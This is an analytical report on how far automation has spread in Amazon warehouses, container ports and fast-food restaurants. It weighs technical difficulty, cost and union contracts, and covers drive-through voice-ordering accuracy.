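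The Tracy warehouse, which opened in 2023, covers about 130,000 square metres and uses hundreds of robots to carry goods, sort packages and move carts. Stenlund reports Amazon's claim that its newer, more automated centres are about 25 per cent more productive. The company hasn't shown how much of that gain comes from the robots and how much from better buildings.

Amazon has also dropped robots that it had promoted heavily. Its October 2025 announcement, *Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna* (Greenawalt, 2025), presented Blue Jay as a system of several arms that could pick, stow and consolidate goods in one place. Amazon was already testing it in South Carolina, where it could handle about 75 per cent of the types of item that the company stores. Amazon credited AI and simulation with cutting Blue Jay's development to just over a year, compared with three or more for Robin, Cardinal and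 Sparrow, and planned to make it a core technology of its same-day delivery sites. On 25 February 2026, the company stated in a note added to the announcement that it no longer used Blue Jay in its operations, though the underlying technology would continue to support its staff.

The note gave no reason. The system may have been too unreliable or too expensive, or another design may have looked better. It could handle three-quarters of item types in a test, but it stayed in use for less than six months.

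Carrying things has been easier to automate. In June 2026 Amazon presented a new Proteus that responds to conversational instructions, as Tucson Post's *Amazon reveals warehouse robot that responds to commands* reported from an event near London. This should make the robot easier for staff to direct, but it doesn't help it pick up loose goods.

### Delivery stations

Automation has hardly reached delivery stations, the last stop for packages before drivers take them to customers. Bishop (2026) wrote in GeekWire that visiting one "can feel like walking into the past" (*Amazon eyes ‘fully automated’ delivery stations*). Workers often sort the packages by hand, put them into bags and set them out for the drivers.

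Amazon has at least considered changing this. In August 2026 Business Insider published details of an internal plan for "fully automated" stations, called Project Tetromino. The document described a $103 million pilot site in 2028, five more sites in 2029 and ten in 2030, with packages moving through 2.5 times as fast as they do now. The project might use technology from Boxbot, a Californian start-up whose conveyors and storage trays put parcels in the right order for loading a van.

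Amazon told GeekWire that the details were inaccurate and did not reflect its current plans. Even if the document was right, most delivery stations would still depend on manual sorting in 2030.

### Other operators

Ocado, a British online grocer, divides the work in much the same way as Amazon. *Motion Generation With Environmental Constraints* (2026) describes how machines bring a bin with one type of grocery to a worker's station, where the worker moves the right number of items into a delivery bag. More bins follow until the order is complete.

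That paper describes a laboratory version of the task, in which a robot hand picked up apples, tennis balls, cylinders and net bags of limes. The researchers tilted the bin by five degrees so that the pile always slid back against the same wall, and the robot didn't need a camera to find it. If the robot grabbed too many items, it dropped them back and tried again. Simple changes to the surroundings like this are possible in an enclosed workplace, but the test used only four kinds of items, far fewer than a working Ocado warehouse handles.

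Some operators use robots without fencing off a large part of the building. *CARVS* (2026) describes a warehouse where robots carry totes through narrow aisles while people walk among them, picking and packing. The robots use laser sensors to find their way and avoid the workers. People do the picking because current grippers can't reliably handle every product. By 2019, 6 River Systems was selling a similar robot, a cart that followed workers around, and other makers of mobile robots were working with DHL, FedEx and Walmart.

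Item-handling arms were in commercial use outside Amazon before Vulcan. In 2019 Kindred AI, a San Francisco start-up, was already selling an arm that grasped and sorted items for retailers such as Gap. Sorting a clothing retailer's stock is a narrower task than picking from a million products, so the earlier date probably reflects how much easier the work is with a small range of goods.

There seems to be no reliable count of how many warehouses have little or no automation. Even at Amazon, up to a quarter of orders in 2024 started in buildings without robots. The share at smaller firms is probably much higher, since they have fewer orders to spread the cost of robots across.

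### The evidence on enclosed workplaces

Comparing driverless vehicles in warehouses with those on public roads gives the best evidence that enclosed workplaces are automated first. Amazon had 15,000 driverless machines carrying shelves in 2014, six years before Waymo opened to the public in Phoenix. At the start of 2026, Waymo had about 3,000 cars and Amazon had over a million robots. The warehouse vehicles could come first because Amazon controlled the floor, marked it with codes and kept people off it. Some warehouse robots share aisles with workers, so a fence isn't essential, but even these robots move slowly and can stop without endangering anyone.

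Automated picking, however, has lagged behind robotaxis. Waymo's cars were already covering millions of miles without a driver in 2024. A year later, Amazon's Vulcan robot was picking goods from a few shelves in a couple of buildings. Amazon controls those buildings as fully as it controls the robots' floor, and has tried to automate picking since at least 2015. So a difficult task in an enclosed workplace can take longer to automate than driving on city streets. The degree of control over a workplace predicts the order of automation much better when the tasks need similar skills.

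People still handle many of the goods partly because the goods vary so much, and Amazon can't standardise them as it does its pods, totes and floors. Cardboard boxes partly solve this problem, so robotic arms could handle packages before they could handle loose goods.

Some work that should suit machines is still manual, though. People still sort parcels at Amazon's delivery stations, even though the stations are enclosed, the parcels have labels, and Amazon has robots that can sort parcels elsewhere. The US warehousing industry also still employed more than a quarter of a million operators of forklifts and similar vehicles in 2025. That figure isn't enough to tell whether machines have started to replace these operators, but machines clearly haven't replaced most of them.

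Cost is a plausible explanation for both. A delivery station may handle too few parcels, during too few hours, to pay for the equipment, and a small warehouse with two forklift drivers has little to gain from replacing them. Or the remaining tasks may be harder than they look, since a forklift driver also has to judge damaged pallets and badly stacked loads. Amazon doesn't publish what its machines cost or what they save, so the warehouse record doesn't show which explanation is right.

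## Container ports: old technology, uneven results and union contracts

Container terminals used driverless vehicles and cranes long before machine learning could have helped much with either. According to the port economists Knatz, Notteboom and Pallis, the first automated terminal opened in 1993 at Maasvlakte in Rotterdam. That was 27 years before Waymo opened to the public in Phoenix. Yet the shipping magazine Hansa (2021) reported on an International Transport Forum study that found only 53 terminals in the world had automated any of their container handling. Together they had about 4 per cent of global capacity, even though terminals look well suited to machines: they are mostly enclosed, and containers have standard shapes.

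### From the ship to the gate

Dockworkers usually have to unfasten a container before a crane can lift it off a ship's deck. Steel fittings called twistlocks join the corners of stacked containers, and steel rods brace the stacks. Undoing both by hand is known as unlashing. Some twistlocks come up with the container, and other workers remove them on the quay. *ABP invests in safer container handling* (Strong, 2026) reports that ABP, a British port company, has installed stations for this work at its Humber terminals to reduce the risks.

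A person also controls the quay crane that brings the container ashore. The International Transport Forum found no terminal with fully automated quay cranes, although a few had moved the operator from the crane's cabin to a desk elsewhere in the port. The lift is hard to automate because the ship moves with the water while the container swings on its cables. Some cranes have two trolleys. An operator uses the first to move the container from the ship to a platform on the crane, and the second automatically lowers it to a waiting vehicle.

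In a conventional terminal, a driver takes the container to the yard. Automated terminals mostly use guided vehicles that follow set routes. At the TraPac terminal in Los Angeles, driverless machines four storeys high straddle a container, lift it and carry it to the stacks (Dillow and Rainwater, 2018, *U.S. Ports Take Baby Steps in Automation*).

An automated crane stacks each container and later fetches it using the position in the terminal's records. The harder problem is reaching containers buried under others. To retrieve a container chosen at random, the crane has to move an average of two others in a stack of five, but only one in a stack of three. Stacking higher saves land but makes more work for the cranes, unless the software can predict which containers will leave first. When a truck arrives to collect a container, a person at a remote desk may guide it the last few inches onto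 the truck.

At the gate, radio tags identify each truck and cameras read the container's number. One terminal operator told GAO that its clerks used to deal in person with nearly 5,000 trucks a day. They now work away from the traffic. Port Strategy's *HHLA advances remote rail crane operations* (2026) describes new remote-controlled cranes for loading containers onto trains at Hamburg's Altenwerder terminal.

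| Step | Automated method | In use since | Machine learning? | What people still do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlashing | Self-releasing twistlocks; a ship that needs no lashing | 2026 for the ship | No | Most of the work |
| Quay crane | Remote control; automatic second trolley | 2021 or earlier | Not required | Control the lift from the ship |
| Yard transport | Guided vehicles | 1993 | Not at first | Drive, in most terminals |
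| Stacking | Automated cranes | 1993 | No | Guide some containers onto trucks |
| Gate | Radio tags and cameras | 2000s | Sometimes, to read images | Check records and sort out exceptions |

### What machine learning has added

Most of this equipment existed before machine learning came to ports. At gates, machine-learning software can read dirty or dented container numbers that a fixed template could not match. The Spanish port of Valencia uses machine learning to forecast truck traffic, according to *The Impact of Automation on the Efficiency of Port Container Terminals* (Tsagkaris and Moschovou, 2025).

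The larger change is in yard vehicles. A guided vehicle needs a prepared route, which is expensive to add to a working terminal. A driverless truck that can perceive its surroundings could use the existing roads. A yard is enclosed, unlike a city street, but it has fewer landmarks. *Robust and Real-Time Detection and Tracking of Moving Objects*, a 2018 paper on laser sensing for port vehicles, describes terminals as difficult places for such trucks because there are few fixed paths or signs and whole areas of stacked containers can change in a short time.

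Researchers are also applying machine learning to terminal traffic. Terminals group containers by destination, so when a big ship unloads, many vehicles head for the same few points and queue. *Spatiotemporal Coordination of Intelligent Autonomous Vehicles in Automated Container Terminals*, published in October 2026, addresses this with reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions and improves by being scored on the results. It names congestion and poor coordination as continuing limits on yard transport. Amazon has much the same problem with its shelf-carrying robots, and in both cases the driverless fleets were running before machine learning was applied to their traffic.

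### Lashing in late 2026

Lashing has stayed manual longer than other port work, much as picking has in warehouses. Davison (2026), in *On the lash*, divides the possible replacements for manual lashing into mechanical, hydraulic and structural systems.

The most widely sold replacement is the fully automatic twistlock, which releases when the crane lifts the container, so nobody has to unlock it. MacGregor, which makes them, has sold more than a million, according to gCaptain's *MacGregor Leads Lashing Innovation with Hippo Fully Automatic Twistlock* (2026). At four per container, that is enough for about 250,000 containers at a time. Workers may still have to fit and remove rods on the taller stacks.

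A more ambitious approach is to eliminate the twistlock. ICHCA International's *AutoLash Corner Casting and Ship-to-Shore Spreader* (2026) describes an entry for a safety award that combines a new corner fitting for containers with a new lifting frame for cranes. A terminal can buy the frame, but it can't replace the corner fittings on every container that arrives.

Shipbuilders have now found a way to eliminate most lashing work. In the third quarter of 2026, HD Hyundai delivered what it calls the world's first "Lashing-Free" container ship to the French line CMA CGM. *Widespread container securing system innovation* (Bylett, 2026) explains that the ship's cell guides, the vertical rails that hold containers in place below deck, continue above the deck. Large hatch covers would normally block the rails, so HD Hyundai replaced the covers with portable benches the size of a 40-foot container,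 which an ordinary port crane can lift. The company says the ship can also carry over 10 per cent more cargo weight on deck.

According to a market research firm cited by Bylett, Maersk is trying to connect lashing equipment to its fleet-monitoring systems, and COSCO is testing lashing robots. Neither company has reported results. So at the end of 2026 one new ship could largely do without lashing, while terminals still needed people to lash containers on thousands of others. Terminals also depend on shipping lines to pay for lashing-free ships, although much of the labour saved is the terminals'.

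### Are automated terminals faster?

The most widely cited study, the International Transport Forum's *Container Port Automation* (2021), reviewed which steps terminals had automated and how this had affected performance, cost and safety. It concluded that automated ports were generally no more productive than conventional ones, and that a port's size, location and organisation mattered more than automation. Most automated ports had automated only the yard, while about a third also had driverless transport from the quay.

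GAO's 2024 findings are similar, though they rest mainly on interviews with 34 ports, terminal operators and other organisations. Nine of the ten foreign ports GAO selected had equipment automation, compared with four of the ten largest US ports. Some operators said automated equipment let them stack containers more densely. Two said that, after several years, theirs was still slower than conventional equipment. Automated equipment also breaks down more often, and rain and fog can stop its sensors from working. Interviewees were much more positive about process automation, such as gates and shared data systems, which most said had improved performance.

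Tsagkaris and Moschovou compared 20 ports in and around the Mediterranean, scoring each on how many containers it handled relative to its berths, land and equipment. A score of 1 meant that no other port, or mix of ports, did better with similar resources. More automated ports tended to score lower, by 0.04 to 0.08 for each standard deviation on the automation index, depending on the model. This is weak evidence about driverless yards, because the index also gives credit for digital projects and investment. The study found a stronger result for ship calls, which is that big ships with a lot of cargo to unload make a port look efficient. An increase of one standard deviation in containers per call went with a score about 0.19 higher.

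Some evidence favours automation. *Modelling of integrated scheduling problem of capacitated equipment systems* cites an evaluation of 20 automated terminals, including those in Rotterdam, Hamburg and Shanghai, that found clear advantages in performance, safety and profit. Knatz and her colleagues surveyed operators of automated terminals, who mostly said they had got the benefits they expected, though operators who have spent a billion dollars on a terminal have some reason to report success. PortNews' *Automation?* reports a study that found no productivity gain, but two dockworkers' federations commissioned that study, so it may be biased too.

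The sceptics have better evidence on speed. GAO and the Forum had no obvious stake in the answer, and a 2017 McKinsey survey found that people in the industry also thought automated ports were less productive, though safer and more predictable. Evidence on cost is much scarcer because operators rarely publish evaluations of their projects.

### What the machines cost

An automated terminal can be cheaper to run even if it is slower. According to Dillow and Rainwater, APM Terminals told the Wall Street Journal that its automated terminal in Rotterdam needed half the labour of its conventional one there. In a report quoted by King (2019), McKinsey estimated that automating a newly built terminal is justified only if operating costs are 25 per cent lower than at a conventional terminal, or if productivity is 30 per cent higher and operating costs are 10 per cent lower.

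If labour makes up 60 per cent of a terminal's operating costs, and automation halves labour costs without changing anything else, operating costs fall by 30 per cent, which is enough to pass McKinsey's first test. If labour makes up only 40 per cent, they fall by 20 per cent, which is not enough. This is why the Forum found that the savings depended heavily on local wages and on how many workers the machines replaced.

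The Californian projects have large costs to recover. Dillow and Rainwater put the cost of automating the 210-acre TraPac terminal at more than $1 billion of public and private money, and the Long Beach project at more than $1.3 billion. *Landscape Review of Electrification, Automation, and Labor in California Ports* (Moeinaddini, 2026), a later review for California's transport department, cites $1.5 billion for Long Beach and over $617 million for TraPac. The two TraPac figures probably cover different parts of the work.

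Interest at 5 per cent on $1.5 billion is $75 million a year. If a dockworker cost $150,000 a year in pay and benefits, the terminal would have to employ 500 fewer just to cover the interest. A project that large also has to bring in money by handling more containers. One US operator told GAO that its ten-year rebuild had doubled the terminal's capacity and that its total labour costs had risen, partly because of the expansion.

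Several people GAO interviewed said automated equipment could take 10 to 20 years or more to pay for itself, by which time it may be due for replacement. One estimated that a terminal must handle at least 2.5 to 3 million TEU (20-foot container equivalents) a year to make the investment worthwhile. Most US container ports handle less than that. McKinsey's *The future of automated ports* reports that returns at some automated ports were up to one percentage point below the industry norm of about 8 per cent.

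The two official studies differ on which terminals suit automation best. GAO heard that ports where containers mostly move from one ship to another are good candidates, because they handle fewer trucks and trains. Singapore gave this as a reason for automating. The Forum preferred gateway ports, which serve their own region, because their volumes are steadier and expensive machines stand idle less often. Singapore's port may be large enough to keep its machines busy despite less steady volumes.

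### Shanghai and Hamburg

Shanghai, the world's busiest container port, opened its automated terminal at Yangshan in late 2017. Because the site was new, designers could arrange the quay, roads and stacks around the machines without interrupting existing business. The terminal also fitted national policy. *Collaborative scheduling of dual-trolley quay cranes and AGVs via speed-control strategy* describes Chinese government guidelines that set goals for 2027, including automated transfer and stacking of containers.

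Most operators have to automate a terminal that is already working, as PTI (2026), a port technology journal, points out. HHLA, Hamburg's main terminal company, has run an automated terminal at Altenwerder since 2002 and has been extending automation while ships continue to call. Its Hamburg terminals handled 4.2 million TEU in the first nine months of 2026, 7.7 per cent fewer than a year earlier, according to *Hamburg terminal disruptions hit throughput* (Strong, 2026). Operating profit in its container business fell by 51.3 per cent to €29.4 million. Jeroen Eijsink, the chief executive, said the company was focusing on "stabilising automated processes" and improving handling quality.

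Besides automation, Strong lists strikes, bad weather, changes in trade, and higher pay and energy costs as causes, and HHLA hasn't published how much each contributed. The profit figure still shows how expensive a difficult conversion can be. A terminal's costs hardly fall when it handles fewer containers, so a modest loss of traffic can wipe out much of its profit. HHLA has since cut its planned investment for the year, partly because it rescheduled some of the automation work.

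A US operator told GAO that it would not have automated without new, undeveloped land, which fits this contrast. Nobody has published comparable accounts for Yangshan and Hamburg, so the contrast doesn't prove that Yangshan is more profitable. It also doesn't show how much of any advantage comes from a new site and how much from a state-backed owner.

### Contracts on the US West Coast

West Coast dockworkers have largely accepted automation in exchange for money and guarantees. In 2002 their employers locked them out for about ten days in a dispute partly over computer systems for tracking cargo, and the next contract let employers introduce those systems. In 2008 the International Longshore and Warehouse Union (ILWU) agreed to let employers automate whole terminals in return for substantial benefits, according to a fact sheet from the employers' association, PMA (2025).

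In the contract language that PMA quotes, the parties recognise that robotic terminals "necessarily" displace "traditional longshore work and workers". In return, ILWU members maintain and repair the machines, and eligible registered dockworkers who can't get full-time work receive a guaranteed weekly income. According to Moeinaddini, the 2022–2028 contract also requires automated terminals to employ a minimum number of people, remote equipment operators to work at the terminal, and employers to retrain affected workers. An employer who breaks the rules may lose the right to introduce new technology until the parties settle the matter.

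### The 2024 strike and the East Coast contract

The International Longshoremen's Association (ILA), which represents dockworkers from Maine to Texas, has taken a harder line on automation. Its members struck for three days in October 2024 and returned to work after employers offered a pay rise of about 62 per cent over six years, with automation still to be negotiated. In November the union broke off talks over semi-automated equipment, as Angell (2024) reported in *Zero automation tolerance*. The union and employers reached agreement in January 2025, a week before a second strike was due, and nearly 99 per cent of the members who voted approved it, according to Schuler (2025) in *East and Gulf Coast Ports Avoid Chaos*.

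Article XI of the USMX and ILA's *Master Contract*, which runs until 30 September 2030, sets these limits:

- Employers may not develop fully automated terminals or use fully automated container-handling equipment. "Fully-automated" means "devoid of human interaction".
- No port may use remotely operated ship-to-shore cranes.
- Before buying other new technology, an employer must negotiate staffing and protections locally for up to 120 days. A joint committee then has 30 days to settle any disagreement. If it fails, the matter goes within another 30 days to an arbitrator, whose decision is binding.
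- People may operate new yard cranes remotely, but an operator must control the container's vertical and horizontal movement when the crane serves ships or trucks. Each crane needs at least one operator whenever ships and the gate are both busy.
- An employer who breaks these rules pays $10,000 a day. If the employer refuses to acknowledge the violation, the union may withhold labour.

The first clause is the most famous but probably the least restrictive, because a crane that does everything except the last few inches is not devoid of human interaction. It was also not new, since FreightWaves reported almost the same wording in the deal the parties negotiated in 2018. The staffing rule has more effect. If one person at a desk could supervise four automated cranes, a yard with 20 cranes would need five operators instead of 20, and most of the labour saving would come from that difference.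 Under the contract, a yard with 20 new cranes still needs 20 operators whenever ships and trucks are arriving together.

Under the contract, the union can delay partial automation and make it expensive, but an arbitrator can approve it over the union's objection. The text supports the account that The Maritime Executive attributed to other news outlets, which described a compromise that lets operators introduce technology as long as it doesn't affect jobs. Harold Daggett, the union's president, said the contract gave "full protections against automation".

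The agreement also raised the top basic wage from $39 an hour to $63 by October 2029. Higher wages mean that any machine the contract permits will pay for itself sooner, so the agreement gave employers a stronger reason to automate while limiting how much they could gain from it.

Sharing the gains has an old precedent. Since 1960, East Coast employers have paid a royalty on containers that ILA members don't pack or unpack, originally to compensate dockworkers for the work they lost to containers. Under the current contract, two royalties of $1 a ton still go towards extra pay for dockworkers, and a third helps fund their health care.

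### The Australian dispute

In Australia, the Maritime Union is fighting the ports company DP World's plan to use driverless trucks at its four container terminals there. The union says the plan could threaten up to a thousand jobs. It wants a 28-hour week with no loss of pay for members whose jobs are at risk, according to The Maritime Executive's *Australian Dockers Push Back on Automation and AI on the Waterfront*, from July 2026.

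The union's bargaining position is weaker than the ILA's was in 2024, because Australian law forbids it to strike until its contract expires in 2028. It has turned to advertising and is asking the government to change the law so that workers can bargain over new technology. It also objects to software that DP World is testing to schedule dockworkers' shifts, which office staff normally do.

### Operators' and unions' arguments

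Operators on crowded waterfronts argue that automation lets them handle more containers on the same land. PMA cites a study by Michael Nacht and a co-author that found 44 per cent higher throughput at the automated terminals in Los Angeles and Long Beach than at the others. Critics cite an analysis, included in Moeinaddini's review, that found automated terminals are often 7 to 15 per cent less productive. Both could be right, since a terminal can handle more containers in a year while each crane works more slowly. But the owners also rebuilt the automated terminals, so the 44 per cent difference can't be attributed to automation alone. Critics also suggest longer opening hours and more rail connections as cheaper ways to relieve congestion.

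PMA also says automation is crucial for many terminals to meet California's zero-emission requirements. The unions' answer on this point is persuasive, because an electric truck produces no exhaust whether or not it has a driver. The Forum likewise concluded that ports don't need automation to cut emissions.

Operators also value reliability. Port Economics, Management and Policy's *Container Terminal Automation* reports that early adopters had underestimated how far automation would reduce disruption from labour disputes. The International Transport Workers' Federation, a global union body, objects to this effect and calls some projects "union busting automation", meant to remove unionised workers. Hamburg's experience in 2026 partly undercuts the operators' case, because the port had strikes and trouble with the machines at the same time.

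The unions' main economic argument is that port owners keep the gains from automation. CICTAR, a tax campaign group, calculates in a report prepared with the Australian union that dockworkers' share of DP World's Australian revenue has fallen from about half to about a third since 2019. CICTAR expects driverless trucks to reduce the share further while charges to customers stay the same. The driverless trucks did not cause this fall, which came before them, and CICTAR attributes the rise in revenue to higher charges. But if DP World can raise its charges that easily, it has little reason to pass on savings from automation, so the forecast may still be right.

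Unions can be right that port machines are slow and expensive and still have reason to worry about their members' jobs. Acemoglu and Restrepo's work on pay premiums suggests that a machine that replaces well-paid dockworkers can save their employer money without making the port more efficient.

### Cost and bargaining against technical difficulty

Technical difficulty explains reasonably well which tasks terminals automated first. Stacking and yard transport came first because containers are standardized and the terminal controls the yard. By 2021 no terminal had fully automated its quay cranes, and lashing, which secures containers to the ship, is still mostly manual. Union contracts can't explain that, because some ports have weak unions and wealthy owners.

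Any operator could have bought driverless vehicles since the 1990s, yet most still employ drivers in an enclosed yard, so the availability of the technology does not explain why some terminals automated and others did not. According to Tsagkaris and Moschovou, Asia has 32 per cent of the world's automated terminals, Europe 28 per cent and Oceania 13 per cent. Asia handles well over half of the world's containers and Oceania only about 2 per cent, so Oceania has far more automated terminals than its traffic would suggest. This fits the view that terminals automate where labour is expensive, as it is in Australia. China is an exception, with large automated terminals and lower wages, but it also has new sites, enormous volumes and government support.

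Comparing the two US coasts gives a rough indication of how union contracts affect automation. West Coast employers have had a clear right to automate since 2008 and East Coast employers have not, yet in 2018 the country had four automated terminals, two on each coast. The contracts seem to have had more effect on how much each terminal automated. Long Beach has both driverless vehicles and automated cranes. Labor Notes' *Longshore Deal Secures New Automation Language and Big Pay Bump*, written from the union side, points out that East Coast employers would now struggle to introduce that combination.

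This comparison can't fully separate the effects of cost and bargaining. Some operators told GAO that they hadn't tried to automate because they expected their unions to resist, and there is no record of a dispute over projects that were never proposed. But many West Coast terminals have kept their drivers for 18 years after winning the right to replace them, which suggests that the machines were not worth the money at most of those terminals.

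## Restaurants: ordering was automated before cooking

Restaurants automated ordering first, and people still do most of the work with food. If the workplace determined the order of automation, machines should have taken over frying and filling bowls before any work that involves customers, because kitchens are enclosed and few restaurant workers have a union contract that could keep machines out.

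| Work | Machine | Uses machine learning? | Extent of use | What people still do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordering and payment | Kiosks and phone apps | Mostly not | Most large chains | Serve customers who don't use them |
| Ordering by voice | Drive-through software | Yes | A small minority of restaurants | Take over when it fails |
| Preparation | Cutting and portioning in factories | Mostly not | Common in chains | Wash, chop and marinate the rest |
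| Cooking | Timed fryers and grills | No | Common | Load and empty them |
| Cooking | Fryer arms | Yes | Rare | Restock, season and bag |
| Assembly | Bowl-filling machines | Not required | A few dozen restaurants at most | Refill, finish and clean |
| Cleaning | Dishwashers | No | Common | Clean tables, floors and equipment |
| Serving | Wheeled tray carriers | Partly | Some restaurants | Put plates on the table |
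| Delivery | Pavement robots | Yes | A few thousand robots | Load them and help from a distance |

Chains mechanised parts of cooking long before they had ordering screens. With a timed fryer, or a grill that heats a patty from both sides, the cook doesn't have to judge when the food is done. But someone still has to load the fryer, empty it and put the meal together. As in warehouses, most of the remaining manual work is handling.

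### Screens and apps

Self-order kiosks need no machine learning, because customers enter their own orders. Like a port's automated gates, they handle information but not physical work.

McDonald's chief executive demonstrated an ordering kiosk in New York in November 2016. Wahba (2017) reported in Fortune that the company planned to let customers order and pay on their phones at all of its roughly 14,000 US restaurants by autumn 2017. Over the next few years, it also put kiosks in most of them. Chipotle went further and changed its buildings to suit its app. It has more than 1,000 drive-through lanes only for collecting online orders, according to *2025 Annual Emerging Experiences* (2025), a study by Intouch Insight, which sends paid shoppers to test restaurants.

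Restaurants later added machine learning to the screens to increase sales. In 2019 McDonald's bought Dynamic Yield, whose software promotes different items depending on the time of day or the weather (Fortune, 2024).

Apps save customers some time by letting them avoid the queue. In January 2025, Intouch Insight's shoppers who ordered by app had their food three and a half minutes after walking in, compared with seven minutes for those who ordered at the counter. Part of that difference is uncounted ordering time, because the app users placed their orders in the car park before the clock started.

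### How a drive-through turns speech into an order

Drive-throughs bring in most of McDonald's business, and a driver shouting at a loudspeaker is harder to serve with a touchscreen. Automating that conversation does require machine learning. A typical system works in five steps:

1. A microphone picks up the customer's voice, and software filters out engine noise and detects when the customer has stopped talking.
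2. A speech recognition model estimates the most likely words.
3. A language model turns the words into items, sizes, quantities and changes from that restaurant's menu.
4. Ordinary software checks the result against the till. If the customer asked for a meal without choosing a drink, the system asks which one.
5. The system confirms the order aloud or on a screen and sends it to the kitchen.

Some newer systems combine the second and third steps. The third is often the hardest. A customer might say, "Two cheeseburgers, no onions on one, actually make that three." This could mean three burgers in total or three without onions. A person at the window would probably guess correctly or ask. The problem doesn't arise at a kiosk, where the customer enters the order on a screen.

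When a drive-through voice system gets an order wrong, it only wastes some food and annoys a customer, and a worker with a headset can step in at any moment. Drive-throughs therefore meet both of Brooks's conditions for successful AI: a person in the loop and minor consequences if it fails.

### Accuracy and staff takeovers

In the January 2025 study, Intouch Insight sent shoppers to 120 restaurants with voice ordering, 40 from each of three chains. Each shopper had to ask for one change to a standard item. The Next Web's *Taco Bell’s voice AI expansion* gives the rate at which staff had to step in at each chain.

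| Chain | Accurate orders | Staff stepped in | Shoppers who found it "easy and smooth" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bojangles | 78% | 3% | 67% |
| Taco Bell | 93% | 30% | 57% |
| Wendy's | 80% | 33% | 23% |

The AI took 83 per cent of orders accurately across the three chains, compared with 89 per cent for employees in the firm's 2024 study. 65 per cent of the AI's errors occurred because it failed to handle the requested change.

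A low rate of staff takeovers is not enough to show that a system works well. The Next Web treats Bojangles' low rate as a sign of a more mature system, but the chain's low accuracy suggests that staff sometimes left the software to finish orders it had misunderstood. Taco Bell's employees stepped in ten times as often, and its customers got the right food more often. Forty visits per chain are too few to be sure of this explanation.

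Accuracy has since improved. Intouch Insight's *2026 Drive-Thru Study* (2026) covers 120 visits in June and July 2026 to Burger King, Taco Bell and Wendy's restaurants reported to use voice AI. Accuracy was 90.8 per cent, up from 82.5 per cent in a similar test in 2025. Intouch Insight's *Drive-Thru Study 2026* (2026) states that restaurants with voice AI were more accurate than those with employee-led ordering.

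The voice-ordering software took some or all of the order on only 92 of the 120 visits and finished 77 without help. The 90.8 per cent accuracy figure corresponds to 109 of all 120 visits, so it appears to include orders that people took. With so few visits, the true rate could be between about 84 and 95 per cent, a range that includes the 89.3 per cent average for all 13 chains in the main study. Restaurants with voice ordering now seem to get orders right about as often as those without it. Customers still have to work harder, since nearly three in ten had to repeat part of their order.

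The takeover rate in 2026 is uncertain. In Intouch Insight's data, staff finished about one in six of the orders that the software had started. But *Checkers & Rally’s AI Cuts Crew Handoffs in Half* (2026), from the payments news site PYMNTS, cites a QSR Magazine report in which AI completed only 40 per cent of observed orders at the same three chains without an employee intervening. That was double the previous year's rate. The two counts presumably define intervention differently, but in both, staff still do a substantial share of the work.

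Voice ordering doesn't seem to make the queue much faster. In 2025 MediaPost reported a time of 3 minutes 53 seconds with AI, against an average of 4 minutes 15 seconds. In 2026 the whole visit took 5 minutes 14 seconds at restaurants with voice AI and 5 minutes 15 seconds at other restaurants in the same chains. This is to be expected, because a car can't leave until the kitchen has made the food. The clearest benefit to owners is in sales. Shoppers heard a suggestion to buy something extra on 79 per cent of visits to the AI restaurants, 20 percentage points more than at the same chains in the main study.

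### McDonald's and Taco Bell try again

McDonald's bought a voice start-up called Apprente in 2019. In 2021 it sold IBM the laboratory it had built from such purchases, and the two companies began testing voice ordering together. They ended the test in 2024 without expanding it. Restaurant Business' *McDonald's gives drive-thru voice AI another shot*, a column from June 2026, concludes that the technology wasn't ready. It points out that the chain's 13,600 US restaurants serve people with many dialects and ways of ordering, which makes a single system hard to build. Voice-ordering software, like driving software, costs little to copy, but local differences make copying it less useful than it looks.

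The same column describes McDonald's second attempt, with Google, in five restaurants. Customers of the new assistant, Archy, see the finished order and total on a screen before they drive forward, according to Techlicious (2026). The company says Archy is 90 per cent accurate, while The Washington Times (2026) traced a separate claim, that it completes about 90 per cent of orders, to a franchisee's account on X. The two figures are not equivalent, because a completed order can still be wrong.

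In September 2026 McDonald's announced it would start installing ArchIQ, the wider system that includes Archy, across the United States in 2027. The finance chief said Archy could eventually save at least 50 hours of labour a week in a typical restaurant, though the company did not intend to reduce staffing (Durbin, 2026, *More tech and hand-breaded chicken coming to McDonald's*). A drive-through open 18 hours a day needs somebody on the headset for 126 hours a week, so the 50 hours in McDonald's own estimate would cover about 40% of that work.

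Saving fifty hours of labour a week, or 2,600 a year, would be worth about $47,000 at $18 an hour, but only if the restaurant actually cut the hours. McDonald's expects a gain of roughly $100,000 a year per US restaurant, and PYMNTS's *McDonald’s Puts AI in Charge of the Drive-Thru* (2026) explains that this figure also includes savings on supplies and marketing. Franchisees will have to spend an extra $800,000 over time on the whole modernisation, of which McDonald's will pay part. Franchisees might hesitate at that amount, although it covers lockers, play areas and better kitchen layouts as well as voice ordering.

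Scales are much simpler than systems that interpret spoken orders, and they have spread further. McDonald's already uses them in 10,000 restaurants to check whether a bag is complete, since they can detect a missing burger by its weight.

Taco Bell moved faster, and its owner planned to have voice ordering in hundreds of restaurants by the end of 2024, as Morris (2024) reported in *Taco Bell is bringing AI to hundreds of drive-thrus nationwide*. Then a customer ordered 18,000 cups of water, and the chain had to rethink its approach, according to Restaurant Business. A simple rule can block this kind of prank by passing any order with an absurd quantity to a person. Accents and complicated requests are harder to handle because no short list of rules covers them.

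Taco Bell kept expanding its use of the software despite its second thoughts. By July 2026, the software was in more than 890 restaurants in 38 states, according to *Taco Bell ramps up voice AI use across nearly 900 drive-thrus* (Revell, 2026). The chain also says that workers at these restaurants quit less often because they no longer have to take every order over a headset (*Taco Bell Says AI Helps Workers Live Más, Quit Less*, PYMNTS, 2026). That is plausible, although the restaurants that got the software first may have differed from the others in other ways.

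The burger chain Checkers & Rally's says its system has taken more than 11 million orders in 2026, and that it has halved the number of orders passed to staff since January. The chain plans to have voice ordering at more than 360 drive-throughs by the end of March 2027. Hi Auto, which supplies Bojangles' system, operates in about 1,000 restaurants. McDonald's abandoned the technology in 2024, and although other chains now use it in hundreds of restaurants, it is still uncommon in the industry. A National Restaurant Association survey published in February 2026 found that only 6 per cent of restaurants used AI for customer orders, according to Restaurant Dive.

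Some owners don't want AI ordering. Andrew Cathy, chief executive of Chick-fil-A, has ruled it out because he considers human contact central to the chain's hospitality (Betz, *Chick-fil-A rules out AI drive-thru ordering*, 2026). Customers seem content with this. Although Chick-fil-A had the slowest drive-through of the 13 chains in Intouch Insight's 2026 study, at just over seven minutes, 98 per cent of shoppers were satisfied.

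### Fryer arms and bowl machines

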